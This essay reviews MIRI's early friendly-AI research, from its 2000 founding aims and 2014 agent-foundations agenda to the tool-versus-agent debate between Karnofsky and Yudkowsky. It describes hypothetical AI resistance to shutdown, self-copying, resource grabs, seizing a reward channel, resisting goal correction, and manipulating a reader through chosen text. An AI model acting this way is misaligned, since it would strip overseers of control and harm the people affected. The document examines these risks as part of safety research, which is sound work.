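# Could early friendly-AI research succeed? The programmes, their critics and the evidence

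## What the early friendly-AI programmes set out to do

Friendly AI is the early name for a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose goals are good for people and stay good as the system changes itself. From 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, tried to describe how to design one. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nobody then had a working design for an AI with the general ability of a person. MIRI's researchers wanted to know what a safe design would require before a working design existed, and people have argued ever since about whether research can be done that far in advance.

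### From a fast AI to a safe one

MIRI began with a different aim. Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) called for a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but redesign itself repeatedly, using the ability it gained each time, until it passed the human level. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. He wanted the project finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he saw it as a race against nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a mind greater than the human one might be able to prevent that.

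Accounts of the founding aim differ. MIRI (2024) described it as reaching smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the charity's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The plan of January 2000, with its deadline and its race, fits MIRI's 2024 account better, while the wording of the filings is closer to what Yudkowsky was writing a year after the plan.

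By then he had taken up the question of goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology might differ from a human's. He still wanted to build AI quickly, and in July 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for building AI, which it cancelled in 2003. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated his real change of mind to late 2002, when he looked again at his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that carrying them out would have ended in disaster. Even after he noticed the problem of friendliness, he wrote, he had not believed that the project could fail. He now decided to write no code until he knew it was safe to go on. MIRI dates its own shift of focus to around 2003.

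The reasoning behind the shift appears in a paper of the following year. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compared two engineering jobs. To build an AI that destroys humanity, a team need only try things until it finds a few that work, whether or not it understands why, and join them into a system that improves itself. To build a friendly one, the team must fix what the system aims at and keep that fixed through every change. An AI trained to make humans smile might end by covering the solar system with tiny smiling faces, since these would satisfy the goal it had actually acquired. (The paper's title names his proposal for the right goal, that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.)

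### The years of outreach, and the turn to mathematics

Little technical research followed at first. From 2000 to 2004 Yudkowsky was the institute's only researcher, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, and by 2006 the institute was putting most of its effort into outreach. That year it held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford University. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) reported about 1,000 attendees for the annual event. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on clear reasoning, known as the Sequences, and in 2009 set up LessWrong, a discussion site from which the institute drew many of its recruits. MIRI has since said that its purpose from 2006 to 2012 was to build communities concerned with threats to humanity's survival and with better problem-solving in general.

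In its own review, the institute counted little published research from 2000 to 2012: a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. It also said that Yudkowsky had made far more progress in private than all of MIRI's workshops made in 2013, but outsiders had no way to check this.

The institute then gave up most of its activities. In December 2012 Singularity University, an unrelated educational organisation, acquired the Summit, and most of the money went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The training in reasoning moved to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality. In January, MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale so that nobody would confuse the two organisations.

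MIRI was left with research, and in its April strategy post it explained why that research would be mathematical (MIRI, 2013). It separated the open questions about Friendly AI that could already be stated precisely ("math problems") from those that nobody yet knew how to state that way ("philosophy problems"). One philosophy problem was how to work out what people would want on reflection. One math problem was the Löbian obstacle, a result in logic that limits how far an AI relying on proof can trust a successor that uses the same rules. MIRI hoped eventually to put all the philosophy problems into mathematical form, as Claude Shannon had done for information in 1948.

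MIRI gave largely practical reasons for starting with the mathematics. Few people could do good work on strategy or philosophy, and MIRI could not easily hire them, but a mathematician can quickly grasp a well-defined problem and enjoy it without worrying about AI. When MIRI posted a draft result online, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. In an October 2013 conversation about strategy, a participant from MIRI also said that the institute had to start making technical progress because nobody else would, and that some strategic insights would come only from doing the technical work. None of these reasons shows that the mathematical problems mattered most for safety.

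The effort was small. A four-person workshop in November 2012 produced a new probabilistic logic. In 2013 MIRI held five more workshops, which 35 researchers attended. Fifteen had doctorates, and three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. At the end of the year MIRI had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them.

### Agents, utility and the ideal case

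The mathematics concerns agents, meaning systems that choose actions for their expected effect on some goal. A program that plans a delivery route by comparing the likely results of taking different roads is an agent, while a thermostat barely qualifies. Theorists define the goal exactly with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

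Since an agent rarely knows what its action will bring about, it weighs each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of o given a, multiplied by the utility of o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a parcel delivered today is worth 10, a parcel delivered tomorrow is worth 8, and a lost parcel is worth nothing. A fast road that gets the parcel there today with probability 0.7, and otherwise loses it, has an expected utility of 7. A slow road that delivers it tomorrow with probability 0.95 has an expected utility of 7.6, so the agent takes the slow road. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. This theorem is largely why MIRI's researchers thought the model would apply to very capable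 machines, however they worked internally.

Much of the worry arises because a utility function covers only what its author put into it. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist outside MIRI, argued that unless its designers take special care, a goal-driven system will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It will do so even if its goal mentions none of these things, because a system built to deliver parcels, for example, cannot deliver them once it is switched off and can usually deliver more with more resources.

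Self-improvement raises the stakes, because an agent that can rewrite its own program may become far more capable than the version its makers tested. It is uncertain how fast this would happen. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the question as one of returns on investment, asking how much more ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. If a gain of 10 points allows a further gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the last, the total approaches 20 points. If each gain allows a larger one, the total grows without limit.

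The best-known attempt to define a perfect agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. On each turn, AIXI sends an output to its environment and then reads an input, which includes a reward. It starts with every computer program that could be producing its inputs and drops those that contradict what it has seen so far. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, which is a weighted average over these programs. No real computer could run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. It is useful as an exact definition of learning and acting well in an unknown world, which engineers can compare practical programs against.

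### The agenda of 2014

MIRI's researchers thought the definition was incomplete, and part of their programme was to repair it. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divided the programme into three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues its goals, making one that helps its programmers correct their mistakes, and specifying goals worth pursuing.

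The branch on reliability, called highly reliable agent design, has four topics, one of which is realistic world-models. AIXI stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through its input and output channels, whereas a real AI is a physical part of the world it reasons about. AIXI also maximises a reward that arrives through its inputs, so a very capable version would benefit from seizing control of the input channel and ignoring whatever the reward was supposed to measure.

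Another topic is decision theory. To choose between actions, an agent must consider what would happen if it took each one, but a deterministic program will take only one of them, and there is no accepted theory of how to reason about the others. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program playing against an exact copy of itself in a game where each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so leads to betrayal, even though the copy will make the same move as the program.

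The third topic is logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every consequence of what it knows, but a real reasoner may have the complete plans of a machine and still be unable to work out what the machine will do. The last topic, Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns an agent that must judge a successor more intelligent than itself. The agent has to find general grounds for trusting the successor, because if it could check in advance everything the successor would do, the successor would not be more intelligent.

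Under the error tolerance branch, Soares and Fallenstein asked for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resisting it or manipulating people about it. They argued that agents lack this property by default, because an agent achieves its present goals better if nobody changes them. Under the value specification branch, they asked how a system could learn what its operators intend. An AI told to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on. It could understand that nobody meant this and still have no motive to stop.

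About half of the document covered reliability because of how the two authors chose problems. They wanted problems that few others were working on, that bore more on safety than on AI in general, and that people could not safely leave to a later AI. They also wanted problems that were "tractable", meaning concrete and open to immediate progress. They held that confidence in an AI requires knowing exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second kind of knowledge has to wait until the system exists, but the first is theoretical, so work on what good reasoning and good decisions are could begin at once. Research on corrigibility had so far produced only toy problems and partial solutions, and the deeper questions about values still belonged largely to philosophy.

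This is a narrow sense of the word, since being able to start work on a problem today does not mean that anyone can solve it. Soares and Fallenstein thought it "less clear" whether their problems could be fully solved.

### A smaller job for the AI

MIRI also narrowed the job it had in mind for its AI. In the plan of 2000 and Yudkowsky's proposal of 2004, the AI would have the power to steer the whole future, so its designers would have to get right everything that people care about, probably on the first attempt. Soares and Fallenstein wrote instead that people need not solve every part of the problem in advance, because early systems could do some of the later research if people could trust them enough. They therefore treated as urgent whatever work a "minimal reliable generally intelligent system" required. They listed as an open problem how to give an agent an incentive to have little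 effect on the world beyond its task.

MIRI's researchers later aimed explicitly for an AI that does one limited task chosen by its operators and leaves the long-run future to people. Such a system needs a much smaller part of human values. The objection that nobody can write down human values therefore counts less against this goal, though it counts heavily against the older one. The system does need to stay within its task and accept correction, and neither requirement is easy to define. For example, an AI cannot avoid all effects on the physical world, because its own memory is physical and whatever it tells its programmers will change what they do.

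### Four questions in one

Some of the later disputes had already appeared in 2008, in the comments under Yudkowsky's account of his change of mind. One commenter, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also wrote that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI. Another commenter saw zero chance that Yudkowsky, or any group guided by his philosophy, would ever build a general AI.

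These are different objections, and "is it tractable?" runs them together. At least four questions hide in it.

- Can the problems be solved at all? A problem may have no solution, or none that anyone could recognise as correct.
- Would the solutions apply to real AI? A theorem about agents with unlimited computing power may be true and still give no help to the engineers of an actual system.
- Would they come in time? A complete theory is of little use if it arrives after the machines that it was meant for.
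- Could this group produce them? MIRI had few researchers and little standing in universities, and a failure on its part would not show that others must fail too.

Answering one of these four questions does not settle the others. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, it asked separately how relevant the research was and how much progress MIRI had made. A supporter who cites a new theorem and a critic who says the work is taking too long may both be right. The later sections answer the questions separately, beginning with the reasons MIRI's supporters gave for expecting the theory to be worth having.

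## The supporters' case for understanding agents before building them

*MIRI's Approach* (2015), by Nate Soares, is the fullest public defence of starting with theory. Soares had co-written the 2014 agenda and was by then MIRI's executive director. His argument and the criteria MIRI used to choose its problems can be summarised as five premises.

1. "Creating a powerful AI system without understanding why it works is dangerous." Testing is essential, but it cannot give enough confidence in a machine more intelligent than its makers.
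2. Nobody can yet say how to program a computer to pursue even a simple goal in the real world, however much computing power it has. Part of the understanding is therefore missing.
3. Solving such problems in principle yields concepts that will help engineers make real systems safer, "regardless of their architecture".
4. People have laid foundations of this kind decades ahead of the technology, so work can start now.
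5. Ordinary AI research is unlikely to supply these foundations, and people cannot safely leave the job to a machine whose reasoning they do not yet trust.

Soares acknowledged that it is controversial to claim that solutions in principle will help whatever the architecture. Most of the argument depends on this claim. Someone can agree that AI nobody understands is dangerous and that important concepts are missing, but still think researchers should study the particular systems engineers build.

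### Why testing might not be enough

Soares illustrated the danger of building without understanding with an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002. They used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit used no capacitors, which human designers consider essential. Its tracks worked as a radio receiver, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had run their search on a simulated board with every feature they thought relevant, they would have left out radio reception and seen nothing wrong.

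The experiment shows that a search can meet its goal in a way its users never imagined, and that a test covers only what the testers thought to include. It is weaker evidence that theory is the remedy, since moving the board to another room would have exposed the problem. Soares answers that when a machine is more capable than its makers, testing it in the real world is itself the dangerous step.

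Jacob Cannell, commenting under the essay, asked why researchers couldn't test much earlier on a population of a hundred childlike AIs and propagate the safest designs as the population became more intelligent. Soares endorsed another commenter's reply that this requires a way to state safety properties so that a guarantee obtained when the system has small resources still holds when it has large ones. Cannell thought that experiments were the best anyone could do, and pointed out that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human populations either.

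### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares looked for missing knowledge by setting aside the practical obstacles and asking what was still too hard. In one thought experiment, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories. The problem is what program to write so that the computer makes as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

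For some tasks there is an answer. Suppose a sealed box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the replies. A cut-down version of AIXI would do very well, provided it could not break the box open and change the score. It needs only the scores predicted by the programs it considers as explanations of the box, so it never has to examine how those programs work.

A program with diamond as its goal would not be given a score to maximize. It would have to model the world, predict the result of each plan and measure the diamond in each predicted future, which means finding the carbon atoms inside the model. Soares knew of no learning procedure, even one needing an impractical amount of computing power, whose models could be inspected this way. More hardware would not help with this problem or with a second one, keeping the program's goal fixed as its understanding of physics improved.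 If it replaced a model built of atoms with one built of protons, neutrons and electrons, "diamond" would still have to refer to the same material.

He used chess to show what people gain by solving a problem in principle. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must conceal a person. Poe reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess does. The Turk did conceal a person, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a computer could do it.

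The idea is that every position p has a true value, f\*(p). In the notation of Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, this is 1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. The rules of chess fix the value of a finished game. Counting from White's side, an unfinished position with White to move has the value

f\*(p) = max f\*(q), over all positions q that White can reach in one move.

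When Black is to move, the minimum replaces the maximum. If the rules ensure that every game ends, a computer could work back from the final positions to the first and never make a mistake.

No real computer can finish this calculation, because there are too many possible games. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion nearly half a century later, relied heavily on approximation, but it still searched a tree of possible moves. A programmer with only Poe's understanding would not have known there was a tree to search. Soares wanted concepts like the search tree for AI, and never proposed running the ideal algorithm.

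Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought the assumption of limitless computing power could lead researchers to study the wrong questions. AIXI can use a single true model of the world at the finest level of detail. A real system has to switch between coarse and fine models as the task requires, so it will never end up with a single true model that contains no carbon atoms. Its related problem is keeping its models consistent, so that its goal means the same thing in each. Sotala expected that anyone building a general AI would have to solve this problem anyway, probably by experiment. If he was right, it doesn't meet MIRI's own requirement that ordinary research be unlikely to solve the problem.

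Cannell compared AI to computer graphics, where a few simple principles support a mass of special-case approximations and nobody bothers with proofs. Soares replied that he did not expect exact solutions. He said people could have made the same argument about the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of ad hoc rules. In his view, a whole class of those systems became obsolete once Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities. Cannell replied that the networks took over in a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, but hand-written rules dominated nearly everything else for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

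In the same exchange Soares in effect made a forecast. He imagined asking a programmer from the future how her AI builds models of the world at several levels, and strongly expected that she could explain the method to him. He also considered that she might not know, because she had simply trained a big neural net for a long time. In 2026 the developers of the leading systems would have to give an answer much closer to the second. His forecast therefore seems poor, but the worry behind it, that people would build powerful systems they did not understand, seems more accurate.

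### What an early mistake costs

In 2017 Soares restated the case in a public reply to Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, who doubted that the research would be very useful. Dewey had said MIRI believed that even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced AI are likely to be catastrophic. Soares instead said that many mistakes that look small early in design produce systems that are extremely hard to align with their operators' intentions.

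He compared them to a decision about the programming language C in the early 1970s. Its designers chose to mark the end of a text with a null character, a byte with the value zero, instead of storing the text's length at the front. A careless C program will therefore copy a long text into a short space and overwrite whatever lies beyond it. Attackers were still exploiting such errors more than forty years later, and by then too much software depended on the convention for anyone to change it.

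Soares, at least, did not demand mathematical certainty, as some critics took MIRI to do. He expected any large program to contain trivial flaws, and he denied that an AI's code must be free of bugs, or literally proved safe, before it is worth running. He also thought that a serious flaw would usually not lead to disaster. Most likely the system would just not work, and another likely result was a system so plainly misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. If a careful team's project failed, he thought the main possibilities were that the team could not get the AI to work, or that it could see the AI was misaligned but could not correct it in any reasonable time.

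The C example is better evidence for taking care early than for developing theory early. Programmers of the time already knew how to store a string's length, so new mathematics would not have changed the decision. To choose differently, someone would have had to foresee decades of hostile input. An example that supports MIRI's argument would have to be one where the designers lacked the concept altogether.

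### Reasoning that the designers can follow

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described the danger more precisely in 2017. She called a system's reasoning "top-level" if its designers understand how it works. She used "subsystem" for reasoning that the top level produces and that the designers do not, by default, understand as an algorithm. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, the designers understood the search through possible moves, the practice games against itself and the rule for adjusting the neural network, but not how the trained network judged a position.

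Taylor then reconstructed MIRI's main worry. The first AI systems able to change events decisively will be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences. If AI develops as usual, that ability will arise in a subsystem the designers do not understand. The subsystem will probably have an effectively random goal, and the result will be a very capable system working against human interests.

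Each step is open to doubt, and Taylor listed ways to avoid the problem. People might do the hard planning themselves and use limited AI systems as tools. The part that researchers understand might continue to contribute most of a system's ability, as she thought it did in AlphaGo. Researchers might learn to align a system even when its reasoning is messy and hidden, as Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, aimed to do. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning and get developers to build AI around it. Developers would still need to direct that reasoning at the right objective. Taylor also conceded that nobody had made a clean argument that MIRI's topics, such as decision theory, were the right way to look for the core. She thought MIRI had chosen them mostly because of intuitions that were hard to argue for.

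Soares clarified that he thought people could build a highly capable AI without understanding good reasoning, and he worried that such a system would be much harder to align. He would have been less worried if building one required that understanding.

By 2017 Soares was arguing that capability may arrive without the theory and that only control will suffer from its absence. This fits poorly with the chess example, in which Shannon's ideas were useful for making a program play well at all. The history of computer chess offers no evidence about Soares's claim.

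### Four arguments under one name

Supporters made different arguments. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguished four arguments that people on both sides had been conflating.

| Argument | Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental usefulness | The research adds something to AI safety | Some results help, and they do not do more harm by speeding up AI |
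| Removing confusion | Alignment is hopeless while people are this confused about agents | Clearer concepts help builders even without an exact theory |
| Precise specification | An exact theory would let people build a safe agent from the ground up | Such a theory exists, and builders can use it |
| Prediction | An exact theory would show how any given agent will behave | The theory covers every agent, including opaque ones |

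The argument from incidental usefulness is the easiest to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer this research to any other. Supporters use the other three arguments to claim that the research is the most important kind of safety work and that alignment will fail without it.

Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build on it through two or more levels, as an economist might try to go from individual preferences to markets and from there to inflation. An imprecise theory is useful close to its subject but unreliable further away. Rice and Manheim use logic to distinguish specification from prediction, with P(x) meaning that people can understand and predict well enough how an AI system x will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)), while prediction needs one that makes it true for all of them (∀x P(x)). A single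 trained network that people could not understand and predict with the theory would refute the claim about prediction but not the claim about specification, because engineers could still use the theory to build a different system.

Other objections also apply to only some of the supporters' arguments. Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. If they are, no exact theory is available, and the arguments from specification and prediction both fail, but people might still become less confused about agents. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, agreed that MIRI's theories would stay imprecise and added that an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a real AI to help align it. His second point threatens the argument from removing confusion. Dewey doubted that even an exact description would be easy enough to apply to a practical system, which is an objection to the argument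 from specification and leaves open whether an exact theory exists. The decision theorist Wei Dai worried that the work might advance AI faster than it advanced safety, which would defeat even the claim of incidental usefulness.

Rice and Manheim also noted that the three stronger arguments hold only if the rival programme, which tries to make machine-learning systems safe directly, is unlikely to succeed. If that programme works, MIRI's theorems could all be correct and useful and still not deserve priority.

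MIRI's staff mostly defended the research as a way to remove confusion. Soares wrote in 2017 that he expected it to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure, rather than each theorem addressing a particular danger. Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, expected people to eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who claimed that the theory would predict the behaviour of arbitrary agents, although some critics seemed to attribute that view to MIRI's staff. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, did hold that view.

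### The precedents

However, the precedents Soares chose are exact theories: Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, and Shannon on chess. These theories show that exact foundations can be very useful, which is more relevant to precise specification than to the looser hope of becoming less confused.

These examples also vary in how well they show theory coming before practice. Turing is the strongest, since he published his account of computation in 1936 and general-purpose electronic computers followed in the 1940s. Shannon already had computers, and his paper on programming one to play chess describes practical shortcuts, such as looking a limited number of moves ahead, as well as perfect play. The rules of chess also defined his goal exactly, while much of the difficulty in AI safety is that nobody can define the goal. Kolmogorov gave formal foundations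 to probability, which gamblers, insurers and astronomers had used for centuries. All of these attempts succeeded. Soares wrote that many people who tried to found a new field in this way had done so, but he did not count those who failed, and nobody can estimate the odds of success without them.

Soares's other evidence was that DeepMind's founders had treated the completion of Shane Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to work on general AI. The thesis was about how to solve a broad class of learning problems in principle. But in his 2017 reply to Dewey, Soares accepted that AIXI, a theory of the same type, had limited influence, partly because it combined ideas the field was already using.

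Yudkowsky used rocketry as a comparison in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world where people have aircraft but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", thinks that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. She is trying to find the speed at which an ideal cannonball, fired on a perfectly round Earth with no air, would circle the planet forever. When Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, Beth agrees. She explains that anyone who could plan a flight to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so failing to solve it shows that they are missing something basic.

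The cannonball stands for MIRI's problem of an agent that must trust its successors. Beth's other puzzle, how to get from changing accelerations to changing positions, stands for logical uncertainty. The dialogue works well as an explanation because it answers the common complaint that no real AI will ever fail for lack of a theorem about proof. But it gives no evidence that AI resembles rocketry. The reader knows that calculus and gravity can be discovered and that Beth needs them, whereas nobody knew whether MIRI's problems had solutions or whether those solutions were what AI needed.

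Newton could also check his theory against generations of careful observation of the planets, while there were no comparable observations for testing a theory of ideal agents. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* moves the story back to 1400, when would-be Moon travellers lacked chemistry, materials science, precision engineering and any systematic way of doing science, as well as a theory of orbits. Engineering would have been as sensible a place for them to start as the theory of orbits.

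The history of rockets and guns gives the supporters' case mixed support. Soldiers in China were using rockets by the thirteenth century, long before anyone could calculate a trajectory properly. Mathematics then improved weapons that already worked. EBSCO's *Mathematics and missile accuracy* describes how, during the First World War, John Littlewood simplified trajectory calculations and Gilbert Bliss allowed for wind resistance and the Earth's rotation. But the physics needed for a Moon flight existed more than two centuries before the flight.

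Steam power is the harder case for MIRI. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first real theory of heat engines until 1824, when he had a century of working machines to explain. So a powerful technology can arrive before its theory, and the theory may be easier to find once the machines exist. Soares could accept the first point, since it is what he feared, but the second is a reason to delay work on the theory until the machines exist.

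Steam engines also became safer largely without deep theory. Boilers exploded and killed people throughout the nineteenth century, and engineers and governments responded with inspections and construction standards. This worked because each explosion was local and left survivors to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares both thought that the worst failure of a very capable AI would allow no second attempt. But Soares also expected most failures to be visible before release, when engineers could learn from them. His account therefore implies that the danger is mainly that a team will see a fault but not have enough time to work out how to fix it.

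## The critics who proposed building tools instead of agents

The supporters' case largely assumes that a highly capable AI will be an agent. Holden Karnofsky questioned this when he was co-executive director of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some to donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. His three main objections to the research were that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extremely dangerous, that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, and that its picture of the future combined too many separate assumptions. He thought the work would probably have no effect, but that if it had one, it would make human extinction more likely.

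### A bet on an untested theory

Karnofsky asked his readers to suppose that the institute had succeeded by its own standards. In this scenario, it has built an AI vastly more intelligent than people and has a formal argument that the AI's utility function is friendly, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people have checked the argument. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome at more than 90% if the institute then switched the AI on.

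Karnofsky's main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He quoted Wei Dai, who had compared the problem with cryptography, where researchers still make mistakes after decades of learning how to prove that a code is secure. The proof may be wrong, or the definition of "secure" may leave something out. For example, a proof may treat encryption as pure mathematics and ignore the time a real processor takes, which an attacker can use to work out the secret key. Karnofsky thought AI could also fail in other ways. The programmers might correctly give the machine their values, but those values could prove catastrophic. Or the goal might be right but the AI's model of the world wrong, in a way that appears only after the AI has changed its surroundings.

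In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) said the purpose of a proof was to show that the AI would keep its goal while rewriting itself, not to guarantee safety. He thought the project might work with such a proof but was sure to fail without one. He agreed that most goals that look plausible at first would kill everyone even if proven stable, so the hard part was finding the right thing to prove. But he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something. He argued that what people want is complicated, but not infinitely so, and that he would be fairly relaxed about the result if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and "no penalty for guessing wrong".

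That last condition is a large concession to Karnofsky, who had complained that a wrong guess would carry an enormous penalty. Yudkowsky was right about the 90% figure, though, since Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for it.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that the task was very hard, and gave more reasons. The builders might prefer an AI that made them rulers of the universe, or nobody might be intelligent enough to succeed. He added that the idea of Friendly AI might even be incoherent. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but nothing yet proves that an agent can stably optimise the world according to a fixed set of preferences. He still thought people should try, because otherwise an unfriendly AI was almost certain. In his view, the first objection therefore mattered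 only if the second was right and there was something safer to build. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that even if his own alternative turned out not to be safer, future progress might produce another one that was.

### How a tool differs from an agent

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model for a safer AI. When someone requests directions, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and see another. The program is much better than a person at planning routes, but it has no goal that depends on which route the user takes, so deceiving the user would serve no purpose.

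He described the difference using two short sets of instructions, in which D is the data the program already has and P is the quantity it uses to score actions.

- **Tool:** calculate which action A would maximise P, according to D. Then display A, its likely effects and other actions that score well.
- **Agent:** calculate which action A would maximise P, according to D. Then carry out A.

The calculation is the same in a tool and an agent. If programmers can separate it from the step that acts on the result, they can leave that step out. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

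*Tools versus agents*, an essay on Karnofsky's proposal, gives the example of an AI asked to "prevent human suffering". The AI finds one plan that would kill all humans and another that would cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out the first plan if it scored that plan higher, whereas a tool would show both plans to someone who could see what was wrong with the first.

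The institute had already considered "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but it had mostly pictured them as agents that people were trying to confine. Karnofsky's tool would have no goal of its own and so no reason to escape. Before building an agent, people could also use the tool to predict what that agent would do with a given utility function. He thought a sufficiently capable tool might help so much with designing a Friendly AI that all the earlier theory would become unnecessary.

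Karnofsky expected three replies. The first was that advanced AI would arise by improving itself and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that a tool might do something dangerous to get more data. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if more would help, can explain what it recommends collecting and why. The third was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He thought anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore Friendliness theory, because using it would slow them down, so the remedy would be security measures to stop such people.

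### What "display the plan" leaves out

Yudkowsky thought the proposal seemed safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. In an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters, Karnofsky had sketched a program that tries every possible action and reports the best. No real planner can do this for difficult problems. A computer can work out what any series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers needed about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are always enough to solve it. A practical planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends on which plans its search generates most easily as well as on what the user asked for.

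In his reply, Yudkowsky listed four abilities the tool would need that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting the effects of actions, finding good plans without trying them all, and explaining the chosen plan. Explaining the plan is harder than it sounds, because the full explanation of a move recommended by Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check the claim.

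The designers might therefore tell the system to choose plans that people will understand and to describe their results accurately. It would then have to predict how its words will affect the reader. Viliam Bur, a commenter, gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, so the prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. Although the program only displayed text, it acted as an agent by choosing that text for its effect on a person.

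This is a good objection to a tool that optimises its explanations, but a weaker one to Google Maps, which draws every route the same way whatever the driver will think of it. Karnofsky took up that difference in the comments and proposed a tool version of AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The program would calculate the best policy, then use fixed procedures with no utility function to print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means.

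Yudkowsky replied that there would be nothing readable to print, because nobody knows what the symbols inside AIXI's programs stand for. Nobody could give AIXI a goal in the outside world either, a problem Soares later illustrated with the example of diamond. Answering questions about "effects" is also difficult, because every action has countless effects and someone has to decide which are worth mentioning. Unless an AI knew that people value music, it might offer to free a large amount of storage space without mentioning that this would overwrite everyone's music. A tool therefore needs some of the knowledge of human values that an agent needs.

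Karnofsky accepted that these problems were not trivial but said that software developers solved similar ones all the time. His example was Google Maps, which has limited inputs and does not calculate as a person would, but shows the result clearly on a map. Yudkowsky replied that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of finding out. Neither of them checked, although asking the developers could have settled this point, unlike most others in the exchange.

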